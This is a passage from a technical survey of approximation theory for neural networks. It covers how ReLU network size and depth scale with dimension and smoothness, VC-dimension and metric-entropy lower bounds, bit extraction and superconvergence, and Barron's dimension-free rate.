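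Greater smoothness doesn't weaken this bound, which applies in full even to x², a function with derivatives of every order. The deep construction needs about ε^(−d/r) · ln(1/ε) units, so for small ε it is guaranteed to be smaller than any network with L hidden layers if d/r < 1/(2L), or r > 2dL. With ten variables and three hidden layers, this condition requires more than 60 bounded derivatives.

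Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks*, proved a similar limit for the mean-square error in one dimension. Up to logarithmic factors, fully connected ReLU networks with L ≥ 2 hidden layers cannot achieve an approximation rate above L, however large r is. They expect the same in higher dimensions but have not proved it.

Depth has to grow with the smoothness, but not with the accuracy. Petersen and Voigtlaender (2017), in *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks*, studied functions that are smooth except for jumps across smooth surfaces, and measured the mean-square error. Their networks have on the order of (1 + r/d) · log₂(r + 2) layers and reach the best possible rate among networks whose weights each take only about log₂(1/ε) bits to store. They also proved that the number of layers must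 be at least of order r/d. Nagler's networks can also keep a fixed depth as the uniform error ε shrinks.

A rough calculation suggests why the depth depends on r/d. Wide layers can fold an interval many times at once, and L layers of width of order w can multiply numbers with an error of order w^(−L). Keeping this error below W^(−r/d) requires the number of layers to grow roughly in proportion to r/d.

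Moderately smooth functions need very little depth. Liu and colleagues cite a theorem of Yang and Zhou showing that ReLU networks with a single hidden layer already reach the rate r/d when r < (d + 3)/2. In ten dimensions that covers every r up to 6, including the example with 10^30 grid points. More layers can be necessary for this rate only when r ≥ (d + 3)/2, where the curse is mildest because the exponent d/r is already below 2.

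Networks with smooth units don't need the depth even there. Work by Mhaskar and Pinkus in the 1990s established that one hidden layer of smooth, non-polynomial units can reach error ε with a size of about ε^(−d/r). Squaring shows how. If φ is smooth and its second derivative at some point b is not zero, then

[φ(b + hx) − 2φ(b) + φ(b − hx)] / (h² · φ″(b))

approaches x² as h shrinks. Two units and a constant therefore square a number to any accuracy. ReLU has no such point b, because its graph is straight everywhere except at the corner.

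Smooth units need large weights to do this, because the formula divides by h². The classical theorems put no limit on the size of the weights. Liu and colleagues do limit it, but their networks need a few more layers. For smooth units such as tanh and GELU (a rounded version of ReLU common in language models), they reach the rate r/d for every r, with five hidden layers for the mean-square error and six for the uniform error. The weights grow no faster than a power of 1/ε.

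Shallow networks of smooth units and Yarotsky's deep ReLU networks have the same exponent, d/r. The ln(1/ε) layers compensate for the ReLU's lack of curvature but do not change the dependence on the dimension.

### Targets with infinitely many derivatives

Efficient multiplication is most useful when the target is smooth enough that the network doesn't need a grid. A function is analytic if its Taylor series around each point converges to it near that point. For analytic functions, a single polynomial over the whole cube can have an error that shrinks exponentially with its degree p, so p only has to grow like ln(1/ε) to reach error ε.

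The number of polynomial terms still grows with the dimension d. A polynomial of degree 10 has up to 66 coefficients in two variables and up to 184,756 in ten. E and Wang built networks of width d + 4 for functions whose power series converges absolutely on the cube, and these networks need depth of order (ln(1/ε))^(2d) to reach error ε. They call the result significant only in low dimension.

Lai, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Approximation of Analytic Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, improved the power. They obtain an error of at most

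C · w^(−c·L^τ)

with width of order w and depth of order L. The constants C and c depend on d and on how far the function extends analytically into the complex numbers, and τ depends on the balance between width and depth. At constant width τ is 1/(d + 2), so the depth has to grow like (ln(1/ε))^(d+2). In ten dimensions, doubling the number of correct decimal places then multiplies the depth by 2^12, or 4,096. At the other extreme, τ rises to 1 if the width grows slightly faster than L^d and the depth by a further factor of (ln L)². But for d = 10 and L = 10, L^d is already 10^10.

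Depth matters more than width on this class. Lai and colleagues also proved that no network of width w with L hidden layers can guarantee an error below a constant times w^(−2L). Depth appears in the exponent and width only in the base, as in the piece-counting bound. In Nagler's formula for the smoothness class, however, width and depth have nearly equal effects.

Any fixed power of ln(1/ε) grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε, so analytic functions meet the weakest standard for breaking the curse, a dimension-free exponent. These bounds do not meet the stricter standard, because the constant grows too quickly with d. If we bound (ln(1/ε))^(d+2) by C(d)/ε, the smallest C(d) that works for every ε is ((d + 2)/e)^(d+2), which is about 5 × 10^7 for d = 10 and more than 10^160 for d = 100.

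## Can any choice of weights beat that cost for smooth functions in general?

Yarotsky's network needs about ε^(−d/r) weights, which scales like the number of grid cells. The tent argument showed that methods based on samples of f cannot improve on this exponent, but a network's weights can be chosen with full knowledge of f. Even then, the exponent stays at d/r if the weights must vary continuously with f. If the weights can change discontinuously, very deep networks can halve the exponent, but no ReLU network can do better.

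### Weights that vary continuously with the target

A rule for choosing weights is a continuous weight assignment if a small change in f, measured by the uniform error, changes the weights only slightly. Yarotsky's 2017 construction has this property because the only weights that depend on f are the values and derivatives of f at the grid points.

DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in 1989 that any method whose weights depend continuously on the target function needs at least c · ε^(−d/r) weights to reach a uniform error of ε on the smoothness class, where c doesn't depend on ε. The theorem holds for any way of turning W numbers into a function, so it covers polynomials and splines as well as networks of any depth.

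The reason is topological. We can build Lipschitz functions of 20 variables by putting a tent, upright or upside down, in each of the 5^20 (about 95 trillion) small cubes from the tent argument. Each tent has a height of at most 0.1, and at least one has the full height. The list of heights, counted as negative for upside-down tents, is a point on the surface of a cube in 5^20 dimensions. This surface is a stretched sphere, so by the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous rule that assigns fewer than 5^20 numbers to each point must assign the same numbers to some pair of opposite points. Opposite points represent a function f and its negative −f. If those numbers are a network's weights, the network computes the same output for both functions, and at the centre of a full-height tent that output is off by at least 0.1 for one of them.

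A network therefore needs at least 5^20 weights to get an error below 0.1, even when f is known completely. This is the same number as in the argument about samples.

Yarotsky's upper bound was larger than this lower bound by a factor of ln(1/ε). In *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks*, Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk (2019) point out that a network can avoid this factor if it first looks up the Taylor coefficients for the region that contains x and then evaluates a single polynomial, instead of evaluating one for every region.

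Requiring the weights to vary continuously with f is a real restriction, though. Kainen and colleagues showed in 1999 that the best weights generally jump as f changes, even in networks with one hidden layer. A bound on the best approximation networks can achieve must therefore allow for such jumps.

### Counting the patterns a network can produce

Once the weights may jump as f changes, f and −f can have unrelated weights and the topological argument fails. But an architecture with W weights can still produce only a limited variety of functions. The VC dimension is one measure of this variety. If we label an input 1 when the network's output is positive and 0 otherwise, the VC dimension of the architecture is the size of the largest set of points that it can label in every possible way as its weights vary.

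Suppose the same 5^20 tents all have the full height, and the sign of each can be chosen freely. If an architecture can approximate all of the resulting functions with an error below 0.1, its output at the centre of each tent has the same sign as the tent. It can therefore label the 5^20 centres in every possible way, so its VC dimension is at least 5^20. For general r, smooth bumps replace the tents. Bumps spaced 1/N apart must have a height of order N^(−r) to keep their derivatives between −1 and 1, so about ε^(−d/r) of them fit when the target error is ε.

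Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2017 that the VC dimension of a ReLU architecture is at most C · W · L · ln W, for a fixed constant C. Their proof starts from the fact that, for a fixed input, the output is a polynomial in the weights as long as no unit switches on or off. A classical theorem limits how many combinations of signs a collection of polynomials in W variables can have. Applying it layer by layer shows that the network can label m points in at most about (mW)^(WL) ways. If the network can produce all 2^m possible labellings, m cannot be much larger than W · L · ln W.

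Together, the two estimates give

W · L · ln W ≥ c · ε^(−d/r).

A network has no more layers than weights, so W must be at least about ε^(−d/(2r)). An older bound by Goldberg and Jerrum, of order W², removes the logarithm. In the example with 20 variables, the lower bound is of order 5^10, or about 9.8 million weights, compared with 95 trillion for continuous assignments.

The inequality also implies that if the depth is fixed, or grows only like a power of ln(1/ε) as in Yarotsky's network, W must still be about ε^(−d/r) up to logarithmic factors, even if the weights change discontinuously with the function being approximated. Only networks whose depth grows like a power of W can have a better exponent.

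This argument covers only the uniform error, because a network with a small mean-square error could still be badly wrong at some of the bumps. Siegel (2024) proved in *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* that the same limit on the rate applies to the mean-square error. The network must still get most of the signs right for every choice of signs, and an architecture with a small VC dimension produces too few sign patterns to come that close to every choice.

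### One function that stays hard

These bounds apply to a single architecture that must approximate every function in the class. They don't rule out that each individual function is easy to approximate with some network designed for it, since the hard function could be different at each ε.

Yarotsky ruled this out in 2017 by constructing a single function with r bounded derivatives that is hard to approximate. For a sequence of errors ε shrinking to zero, every ReLU network that approximates the function to within ε has at least ε^(−d/(9r)) hidden units, whatever its architecture.

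The proof fits every network with n hidden units inside one large architecture, which has n layers of n units and all connections between different layers. This architecture has on the order of n⁴ weights. By the VC bound, n⁴ must be at least about ε^(−d/(2r)) for the architecture to approximate the whole class, so some function in the class needs about ε^(−d/(8r)) units. Yarotsky then sums such functions for smaller and smaller ε, with coefficients that shrink fast enough that later terms don't interfere with earlier ones. Replacing 8 with 9 in the exponent leaves room for the rest of the sum.

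The exponent d/(9r) is much smaller than d/(2r) but still grows in proportion to d, so designing a new architecture for each target doesn't remove the curse of dimensionality for the smoothness class.

### First signs that jumping weights help

In 2017, networks were known to reach the rate r/d, while the limit was 2r/d. The same paper by Yarotsky gave some evidence that networks could beat r/d. Approximating a Lipschitz function f on [0, 1] to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε parameters if the weights depend continuously on f. Yarotsky built a network with four hidden layers and only about 1/(ε · ln(1/ε)) weights by letting the connections as well as the weights depend on f.

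This network first interpolates f on a coarse grid, then corrects the interpolation on each interval with a shape from a small set. Up to rounding, a Lipschitz function can follow only a limited number of shapes within an interval, so many intervals can share one. For ε = 10^(−6), the construction uses about 286,000 intervals and at most 2,187 shapes, whereas plain interpolation uses a million intervals. Claude Shannon used a similar trick in 1949 to build small Boolean circuits.

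Yarotsky (2017), in *Quantified advantage of discontinuous weight selection in approximations with deep neural networks*, showed that fixed-width networks with fixed connections approximate Lipschitz functions of one variable with smaller error when their weights may depend discontinuously on the function. The error falls by at least a factor logarithmic in the network's size. Improving this factor to a power of W required a different way of storing the corrections.

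### Bit extraction

A weight is a real number, so it can hold a long string of digits. Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir showed in 1998 how a deep network can recover those digits one at a time, a technique known as bit extraction.

A weight can store the digits 1, 0, 1, 1 as the binary fraction 0.1011, which equals 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 0.6875. To recover the digits, we double the number, take the whole part as the next digit, and repeat with the remainder.

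| Step | Doubled value | Digit | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.375 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each step needs one hidden layer. Taking the whole part involves a jump at 1, which a ReLU network cannot compute exactly, but the doubled value z is always a multiple of 1/8 here. The formula

8σ(z − 7/8) − 8σ(z − 1)

rises from 0 to 1 between z = 7/8 and z = 1, where no value of z can fall, so it gives the correct digit every time. A third unit carries z forward so that the next layer can compute the remainder.

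With m digits, the ramp must fit in a gap of 2^(−(m−1)), so its slope doubles with every extra digit. Nagler describes a remedy by Ou and colleagues, who store the same zeros and ones in base 3. Since the digit 2 never occurs, strings that begin with 0 give numbers of at most 1/6, and strings that begin with 1 give numbers of at least 1/3. A ramp of slope 6 fits between them for strings of any length. In this code, the string 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 31/81, or about 0.383.

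### How one weight can describe a whole patch

*Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2018) uses bit extraction to reach the limit for Lipschitz functions. The construction divides the cube into about W patches and interpolates f coarsely across them. It then divides each patch into K finer cells and stores the differences between f and the interpolation for all K cells in one weight per patch.

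A Lipschitz function changes by only a limited amount between neighbouring grid points, so storing the changes takes fewer digits than storing the values. Suppose the largest possible change is one unit and the values along a row round down to 0, 1, 1, 2, 1 and 0 units. The changes are +1, 0, +1, −1 and −1. Adding 1 to each gives 2, 1, 2, 0 and 0, which can be stored together as the base-3 fraction 0.21200. A running total of the changes recovers the rounded values, and each grid point needs only one digit, however large its value.

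The network needs fewer weights because all the patches share one decoder. For an input x, the first part of the network finds the patch that contains x and passes on that patch's weight and the position of x inside it. A single deep, narrow network then decodes the weight. This decoder has about K layers of fixed width, so it adds about K weights.

In total, about W + K weights describe W · K fine cells. If K is about W, the network describes W² cells using on the order of W weights. The cells then have sides of about W^(−2/d), and the error is about the same size. Making K much larger than W doesn't help, because the decoder would then contain most of the weights. This construction is therefore limited to W² cells, and the VC bound shows that no other ReLU network can do better.

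The weights jump because of the rounding. A slight change in f can push one value across a rounding boundary, which changes the digits on either side of it. In the row above, if the second value drops from 1 to 0, the weight jumps from 0.21200 to 0.12200 in base 3, a change of 2/9. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk remark that this suggests gradient-based training would have difficulty finding such weights.

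### The phase diagram

Yarotsky summarised the possible rates in a phase diagram. The results cover all continuous functions, and the error depends on how quickly f can change over short distances. For Lipschitz functions, the results are as follows.

| Approximation rate p | Weight assignment | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1/d | continuous | fixed |
| between 1/d and 2/d | necessarily discontinuous | about W^(pd − 1) |
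| 2/d | necessarily discontinuous | about W |
| above 2/d | impossible | impossible |

The theorem of DeVore, Howard and Micchelli explains the discontinuity, and the VC bound explains the depth (up to a logarithmic factor) and the last row. For example, when d = 20, a rate of 1.5/20 requires a depth of about √W. To reach a rate of 2/d, Yarotsky uses a fully connected network of width 2d + 10 and enlarges it only by adding layers. For d = 20, the width is 50 and each new layer adds 2,550 weights.

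### From Lipschitz functions to smoother ones

Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk extended the diagram to every r > 0, including fractional values, with r/d and 2r/d in place of 1/d and 2/d. The fast rates are called superconvergence, and the fastest of them, 2r/d, is the double rate. Their network stores Taylor coefficients instead of function values. The coefficients in one fine cell can be roughly predicted from those in the previous one, so the network only has to store a correction chosen from a fixed number of possibilities. They also proved that the fully connected network of width 2d + 10 achieves the double rate up to a logarithmic factor for every r, so the architecture can be chosen without knowing how smooth the target is.

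These networks are extremely thin and deep. In 2021 Lu and co-authors allowed the width w and the depth L to vary together and obtained an error of about (wL)^(−2r/d), up to logarithmic factors. This looks like the double rate at every depth, but a fully connected network has about w²L weights, as Yang (2024) notes in *On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions*. In terms of W, the error is about

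(W · L)^(−r/d).

The formula gives the ordinary rate r/d at fixed depth and the double rate 2r/d at fixed width, where L is proportional to W. It also matches the VC bound up to logarithmic factors.

Siegel proved the double rate for larger classes of functions. The smoothness class limits the derivatives at every point, but a general Sobolev space limits only an average of the q-th power of their size, so they can be very large in a small region. Besov spaces are similar but measure smoothness through differences between nearby values. The error here is measured by averaging its p-th power. When p > q, the error is more sensitive to local spikes than the limit on the derivatives is, so an even grid is inefficient and the cells have to be smaller where f is rough. The weights must then also encode where the small cells are, which Siegel achieved with an efficient code for long lists of integers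 that are mostly zero. The networks have width 25d + 31 and reach the double rate whenever 1/q − 1/p < r/d. Yang then extended the result to networks of varying width and depth, with an error of order (wL)^(−2r/d) and no extra logarithms.

In October 2026 Nagler removed the last logarithmic gap for the smoothness class, with the error of order (w² · L² · ln w)^(−r/d) described in the previous section. The factor ln w appears because one wide layer can extract about ln w digits at once. To use this factor fully, the network must store each Taylor coefficient in a fixed number of digits, which Nagler achieves by storing differences of differences. For example, the successive differences of the squares 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 are 1, 3, 5, 7, which keep growing, but the differences between those are always 2. For smoother functions Nagler repeats the step more often, until each entry fits in a single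 digit.

Nagler also proved a matching lower bound for networks whose weights grow no faster than a power of the width. If the weights can be any size, the formula remains optimal as long as the width is fixed or the depth is at most a power of the width. For much deeper networks whose width also grows, the known bounds differ by a logarithmic factor.

Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk showed that the limit of 2r/d holds for every activation function made of finitely many polynomial pieces, not just ReLU. For the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), they could rule out only rates above 4r/d. If a network can also use sine units, its error can fall as fast as exp(−c√W), with only one weight that depends on f. Sine units can look up a digit directly, while ReLU networks are limited by having to extract all the digits before it first. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk regard this result as purely theoretical, and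 it relies on storing the entire target function in one extremely precise number.

### What the double rate saves in 20 variables

For Lipschitz functions of 20 variables, halving the error takes 2^20 (about a million) times as many weights at the ordinary rate and 2^10 (1,024) times as many at the double rate. One more correct decimal place takes 10^20 times as many at the ordinary rate and 10^10 times as many at the double rate.

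The double rate greatly reduces the number of weights needed, but that number still grows exponentially in d. As the error shrinks, the number of weights grows as fast in 40 variables at the double rate as it does in 20 at the ordinary rate. In 100 variables, halving the error still multiplies the number of weights by 2^50. The VC bound shows that no ReLU architecture can reduce the exponent further.

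The constants can be much worse than you would expect from these ratios. The error bound in Yarotsky's 2018 proof contains the factor 3^d · (3d + 1) · (6d^(3/2) + 1), which is about 10^14 for d = 20. Since the error falls only like W^(−1/10), offsetting this factor takes about 10^140 times as many weights. Nagler's bound has polynomial constants, so it avoids the factor 3^d.

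## Is the number of weights the right thing to count?

The double rate relies on weights that each hold a long string of digits. With other functions in place of ReLU, we can take this idea to an extreme. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, give an example with three weights:

g(x) = θ₁ cos(θ₂ cos(⌊θ₃x⌋)),

where ⌊z⌋ is z rounded down to a whole number. For any continuous function on [0, 1] and any ε > 0, some choice of θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ brings g to within ε of it. The error can be as small as we like while W stays at 3, so an approximation rate in terms of W means nothing here.

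### How three numbers can hold a whole function

The weight θ₃ cuts [0, 1] into steps numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and θ₁ sets the overall scale. A single value of θ₂ must then make cos(θ₂ cos n) close to the right value on every step n. We can picture θ₂ cos n as the angle of a clock hand that turns at speed cos n as θ₂ grows, with one hand for each step. No speed is a sum of rational multiples of the others, so the hands eventually come as close as we like to every combination of positions. Yarotsky (2021) used this argument in *Elementary superexpressive activations* to prove that networks of sine and arcsine units can approximate any continuous function of d variables with a size that depends only on d.

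The right combination may take a very long time to appear. With 100 steps and 100 possible levels on each, there are 100^100 tables of values, and each needs its own θ₂. Distinguishing that many values of θ₂ takes about 664 bits, the same number needed to write down the table itself. The formula has few weights because one of them, θ₂, encodes the whole table.

In *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) worked out such a tradeoff explicitly. Their network for Lipschitz functions has depth 5 and a width of d or 4, whichever is larger. Its units round down, take reciprocals, or apply ReLU or squared ReLU. The network labels the grid cells with whole numbers, no two of which share a prime factor, and stores one large integer. Dividing that integer by a cell's label leaves a remainder that gives the level of f in that cell. For example,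 172 stores the levels 2, 4 and 1 for cells labeled 5, 7 and 9, because it leaves those remainders when divided by the labels.

The largest weight has on the order of ε^(−2d) · log(1/ε) binary digits. For a function of two variables with slope and values at most 1, the paper's formula at ε = 0.1 allows about 1.16 million digits. This is far more than necessary, since the table has only 400 cells with 40 levels each, or about 2,100 bits. But the number of cells is of order ε^(−d), so even a more compact encoding of the table would grow exponentially with d.

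### From one variable to many

The step from one variable to many uses a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s while solving a problem of David Hilbert's. Every continuous function on the cube has the form

f(x) = φ₀(s₀) + φ₁(s₁) + … + φ_{2d}(s_{2d}), where s_j = ψ_{1,j}(x₁) + … + ψ_{d,j}(x_d).

Each φ and ψ is a continuous function of one variable. The outer functions φ depend on f, but the inner functions ψ do not. If a network of fixed size can approximate any function of one variable, on the order of d² units are enough for d variables.

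The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves this with an activation function built for the purpose. It follows a different function p_i on each interval [2i, 2i + 1], and the weights effectively select the right one. Simpler activation functions also work. Li, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy*, cite a network of width 36d(2d + 1) and depth 11, which is 29,520 units wide for d = 20. They also built fixed-size networks that approximate the first derivatives of f. Their proof does not use Kolmogorov and Arnold's decomposition, and the width bound then contains a factor of 4^d. The bound is about 2.4 × 10^15 for d = 20.

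A ReLU network of fixed size cannot approximate even x² to arbitrary accuracy, because it has a limited number of linear pieces. Yarotsky proved that most activation functions used in practice have a similar limitation, because the output of a fixed-size network built from them can cross zero only a limited number of times.

A ReLU network could still use the decomposition if it grew as ε shrank, since functions of one variable usually take few weights to approximate. But the functions in the decomposition are very irregular, and Girosi and Poggio objected in 1989 that they are at least as hard to approximate as f itself. *Error bounds for deep ReLU networks using the Kolmogorov–Arnold superposition theorem* (Montanelli and Yang, 2019) uses an explicit version whose inner function has a self-similar graph. To halve the guaranteed limit on how much this function changes, the change in its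 input must be 2d + 2 times smaller. Other versions have Lipschitz inner functions, but the outer functions remain a problem. In the explicit version, they consist of ramps whose slope on the coarsest grid is (2d + 2)^(d+1), or about 6 × 10^14 for d = 10.

Montanelli and Yang therefore restrict the theorem to functions for which the construction never needs a grid finer than some fixed level C. For these functions, ignoring logarithms, the number of weights is of order

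ε^(−(1 + log₂(d + 1))/2).

The exponent is about 2.2 for d = 10 and 3.8 for d = 100, much smaller than d/r. But the restriction is on the steps of the construction, not the derivatives of f, so it is hard to check for a given function. The constant is also enormous, because it contains (2d + 2)^(2d^C) raised to the same power as 1/ε. For d = 10, this factor is about 10^60 even when C = 1. Montanelli and Yang say only that the curse is "lessened".

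### Counting bits instead

We can avoid these tricks by counting the total bits in the weights. The metric entropy of a class at error ε is the number of bits needed to specify any member of the class to within ε. Formally, it is the base-2 logarithm of the smallest number of balls of radius ε that cover the class, where a ball consists of all functions within ε of its centre.

The two descriptions agree because B bits can form only 2^B different strings, so any method of turning strings into functions, whether it uses a network or a polynomial, can produce at most 2^B functions. If every f in the class is within ε of one of these functions, the balls of radius ε around them cover the class. Conversely, if 2^B balls of radius ε cover the class, we can number them and store each f in B bits as the number of a ball that contains it. Metric entropy is therefore the least number of bits with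 which any method can guarantee an error of at most ε.

Storing a function from the smoothness class with error ε takes on the order of ε^(−d/r) bits, so the best possible error with B bits is of order B^(−r/d). The tents used earlier show why fewer bits aren't enough. With 20 variables there are 5^20 tents, and each can point up or down, which gives 2^(5^20) Lipschitz functions. Any two of these functions differ by 0.2 somewhere, so no single approximation can be within less than 0.1 of both. Storing such a function with an error below 0.1 therefore takes at least 5^20 bits, or about 12 terabytes.

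The VC bound does not rule out a network with only about 5^10, or 9.8 million, weights. Each weight would then have to hold 9.8 million bits on average. At 16 bits per weight, the network needs at least 6 trillion weights. If the number of bits per weight is fixed, W is proportional to B, and no network can have a rate above r/d on the smoothness class. The double rate is possible only if the weights become more precise as the network grows.

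### Classical methods and networks, recounted

Mao and Xu converted a range of known approximation theorems from counting parameters to counting bits by rounding every parameter. The number of bits needed per parameter depends on how large the parameters are and how much a small change in them can alter the output. For polynomials, the coefficients are at most 1 and changing them all by δ alters the output by at most about Wδ, so on the order of log W bits per coefficient are enough. On the order of log W bits per parameter are also enough for the other classical methods and for shallow networks.

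In a deep network, later layers can magnify a rounding error made in an early one. If the weights are at most M in absolute value, the error can grow by a factor of about L · ((w + 1)M)^L. Mao and Xu used a double-rate construction in which M can be as large as 2^(CL), so M^L can reach 2^(CL²). Since the width is fixed, L is proportional to W, and each weight needs on the order of W² bits. The network then needs B ≈ W³ bits in total, so an approximation error of W^(−2r/d) is B^(−2r/(3d)) in terms of bits.

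The table gives their results, ignoring powers of log B. (They measure the mean-square error and limit the average of the squared derivatives, which leaves the exponents for smooth functions unchanged.)

| Method | Target functions | Bits per parameter | Proved error with B bits | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials or kernels | r bounded derivatives | about log W | B^(−r/d) | B^(−r/d) |
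| Piecewise-linear finite elements | two bounded derivatives | about log W | B^(−2/d) | B^(−2/d) |
| Sparse grids | bounded mixed derivatives | about log W | B^(−2) | B^(−2) |
| Shallow ReLU networks | Barron class | about log W | B^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)) | B^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)) |
| Deep ReLU networks at the double rate | r bounded derivatives | about W² | B^(−2r/(3d)) | B^(−r/d) |

The missing logarithms are not always harmless. For sparse grids the factor is (log B)^(3d−1), which is the 59th power for d = 20.

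Deep networks do worse than polynomials when we count bits instead of weights. To halve the error for Lipschitz functions of 20 variables, a deep network needs 2^10 times as many weights but 2^30 times as many bits, while polynomials need about 2^20 times as many bits. But Mao and Xu note that their limit on the weights is "not necessarily sharp" and that a better construction might improve the rate.

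Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, make it possible to see where the extra bits come from. They calculated the metric entropy of the set of all ReLU networks of width up to w and depth up to L with weights of at most M. Up to constant factors, it is

w² · L · log₂((w + 1)^L · M^L / ε),

with matching upper and lower bounds when w and L are at least 60. If M = 2^(CL) and the width is fixed, this is of order W³, the same as Mao and Xu's total. So their rounding is not wasteful. Networks with such large weights really can compute that many different functions, far more than the smoothness class requires. With M = 1, the entropy falls to order W², as long as ε is not exponentially small in L.

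Nagler showed that weights of at most 1 are enough for the double rate at every r and d. Reaching an error of W^(−2r/d) then takes only about B = W² bits, so the error is B^(−r/d), the best possible for that many bits. The lower exponent of 2r/(3d) came from the oversized weights in the older construction. Deep ReLU networks can't beat the limit set by the metric entropy of the smoothness class, but they can match it up to a constant factor.

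### How much precision a ReLU network can use

The first networks to achieve this approximated Lipschitz functions of one variable. Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei (2024), in *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks*, studied how the smallest guaranteed error depends on b, the number of binary digits after the point in each weight, and found three ranges.

| Digits per weight, up to constants | Error | What limits the accuracy |
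|---|---|---|
| b below (log w)/L | exponentially small in Lb | the outputs are too coarse |
| b between (log w)/L and L · log w | about 1/(w²Lb) | the total number of bits |
| b above L · log w | about 1/(w²L² · log w) | the VC dimension |

The first range exists only when the network is very shallow for its width. If every weight is a multiple of 2^(−b), each layer can add at most b binary digits to the output. At x = 1, a network with three layers (including the output) and b = 2 can return only multiples of 1/64, however wide it is. In the middle range, w²Lb is proportional to the total number of bits, so the network uses its memory optimally up to a constant factor. Above that range, extra digits in the weights have almost no effect.

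Ou and colleagues also showed how to trade precision for depth. If a network's weights have kb digits on each side of the point, another network whose weights have only b digits on each side can compute exactly the same function. The new network is at most 16 times as wide and k + 2 times as deep, and the bound on its memory grows by a factor of at most 768. A few very precise weights and many coarse ones can therefore compute the same function with similar amounts of memory.

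The number of weights, W, is a poor measure of how much information a network holds unless the precision of the weights is fixed. W is still useful for estimating computing time, since evaluating the network takes about one multiplication per weight. But multiplying numbers with millions of digits takes much longer than multiplying 16-bit ones, so W can be misleading there too.

### A curse of bit complexity?

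Mao and Xu conclude that the real obstacle is "a curse of bit complexity" and that the dimension itself is not fundamental. For the smoothness class, no choice of activation function, depth or discontinuous weight assignment can reduce the exponent d/r once we count the bits in the weights. But the number of bits still grows exponentially with d, so for these functions the curse of bit complexity is much the same as the curse of dimensionality.

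A good rate in bits, like one in weights, can hide a large constant. In Novak and Woźniakowski's class, the partial derivatives of every order lie between −1 and 1, and the metric entropy grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε. But the class contains every polynomial with values between −1 and 1 from a certain space of dimension 2^⌊d/2⌋. Comparing volumes shows that covering these polynomials with balls of radius 1/4 takes at least 2^(2^⌊d/2⌋) balls. For d = 100, an error of 1/4 therefore requires at least 2^50 bits, or about 140 terabytes.

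Mao and Xu's conclusion is less decisive for classes with low entropy. They argue that networks achieve dimension-free rates on the Barron class because the class is small, not because networks have any special advantage. They are right that the class must be small, since no method could achieve such a rate on a class with high entropy. But low entropy guarantees only that some code exists, and the code in the proof is a numbered list of 2^B functions, which no computer could store or search at B = 1,000.

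Two classes with the same entropy may also need different methods. Mao and Xu point out that functions with bounded mixed second derivatives have nearly the same entropy as functions with 2d bounded derivatives. They add that polynomials reach the corresponding rate on the second class. This does not show that the same polynomials would do as well on the first class, where the known rate comes from sparse grids. Deep networks could still have an advantage if one kind of network came close to the entropy limit on many classes that otherwise each need their own method.

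## Which kinds of smoothness remove the dimension from the rate?

A dimension-free rate is possible only on a class of targets much smaller than the smoothness class. Besides letting r grow with d, the best-known way to shrink the class is to limit the functions' high frequencies.

### Barron's class

We can write a wide range of functions as combinations of waves,

f(x) = ∫ f̂(ω) e^(iω·x) dω,

where the vector ω gives the direction and frequency of a wave and |f̂(ω)| gives its strength. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied functions for which

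C_f = ∫ |ω| · |f̂(ω)| dω

is finite. This is the total strength of the waves, with each wave weighted by its frequency. Barron's class contains all functions for which C_f is at most some constant C.

Take any n and any distribution of inputs on the ball of radius ρ around the origin. Barron proved that some network with one hidden layer of n S-shaped units has a root-mean-square error of at most

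2ρC_f / √n.

"S-shaped" here describes any bounded function that tends to 0 on the left and 1 on the right. The difference σ(z) − σ(z − 1) of two ReLU units is such a function, so 2n ReLU units achieve the same error as n S-shaped units. If ρC_f = 1, an error of 0.1 takes 800 ReLU units, or 81,601 weights when d = 100. Halving the error takes four times as many units whatever the dimension, so the approximation rate is 1/2.

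### Sampling neurons at random

The proof first writes f as an average over infinitely many neurons. A wave varies only in the direction of ω, so it is a function of z = ω·x. We can build it from many tiny steps up and down, where each step is a neuron that outputs 0 on one side of a hyperplane and 1 on the other. On the ball, z ranges over an interval of length 2ρ|ω|. A wave of strength 1 has a slope of at most 1 in z, so the heights of its steps add up to at most 2ρ|ω|. The total height V over all the waves is at most 2ρC_f. So f(x) − f(0) is V times a weighted average of steps, some of them with a minus sign. *Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers with classification boundary* (2020) identifies this representation as Barron's main insight.

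Now draw n steps at random, each with probability proportional to its height, and multiply their plain average by V. At any input x, a single draw contributes V, −V or 0, with mean f(x) − f(0) and variance at most V². Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n, so the expected squared error is at most V²/n at every input. Some choice of n steps must do at least as well as the expectation, which gives Barron's bound. The dimension does not affect the rate because averaging reduces the variance by the same factor in any dimension. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the same argument as thinning out an infinitely wide network, using a lemma of Bernard Maurey's.

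The chosen neurons depend on f. Barron proved that if we instead fix n functions in advance and adjust only their coefficients, the worst-case error on his class falls no faster than n^(−1/d). This is because there are exponentially many mutually orthogonal waves of the same frequency, and a fixed list that leaves some out approximates those badly.

### How large the constant can be

Barron's bound has no hidden factor that depends on d, but C_f is an integral over d dimensions and can itself be exponentially large. Consider two functions with values between −1 and 1:

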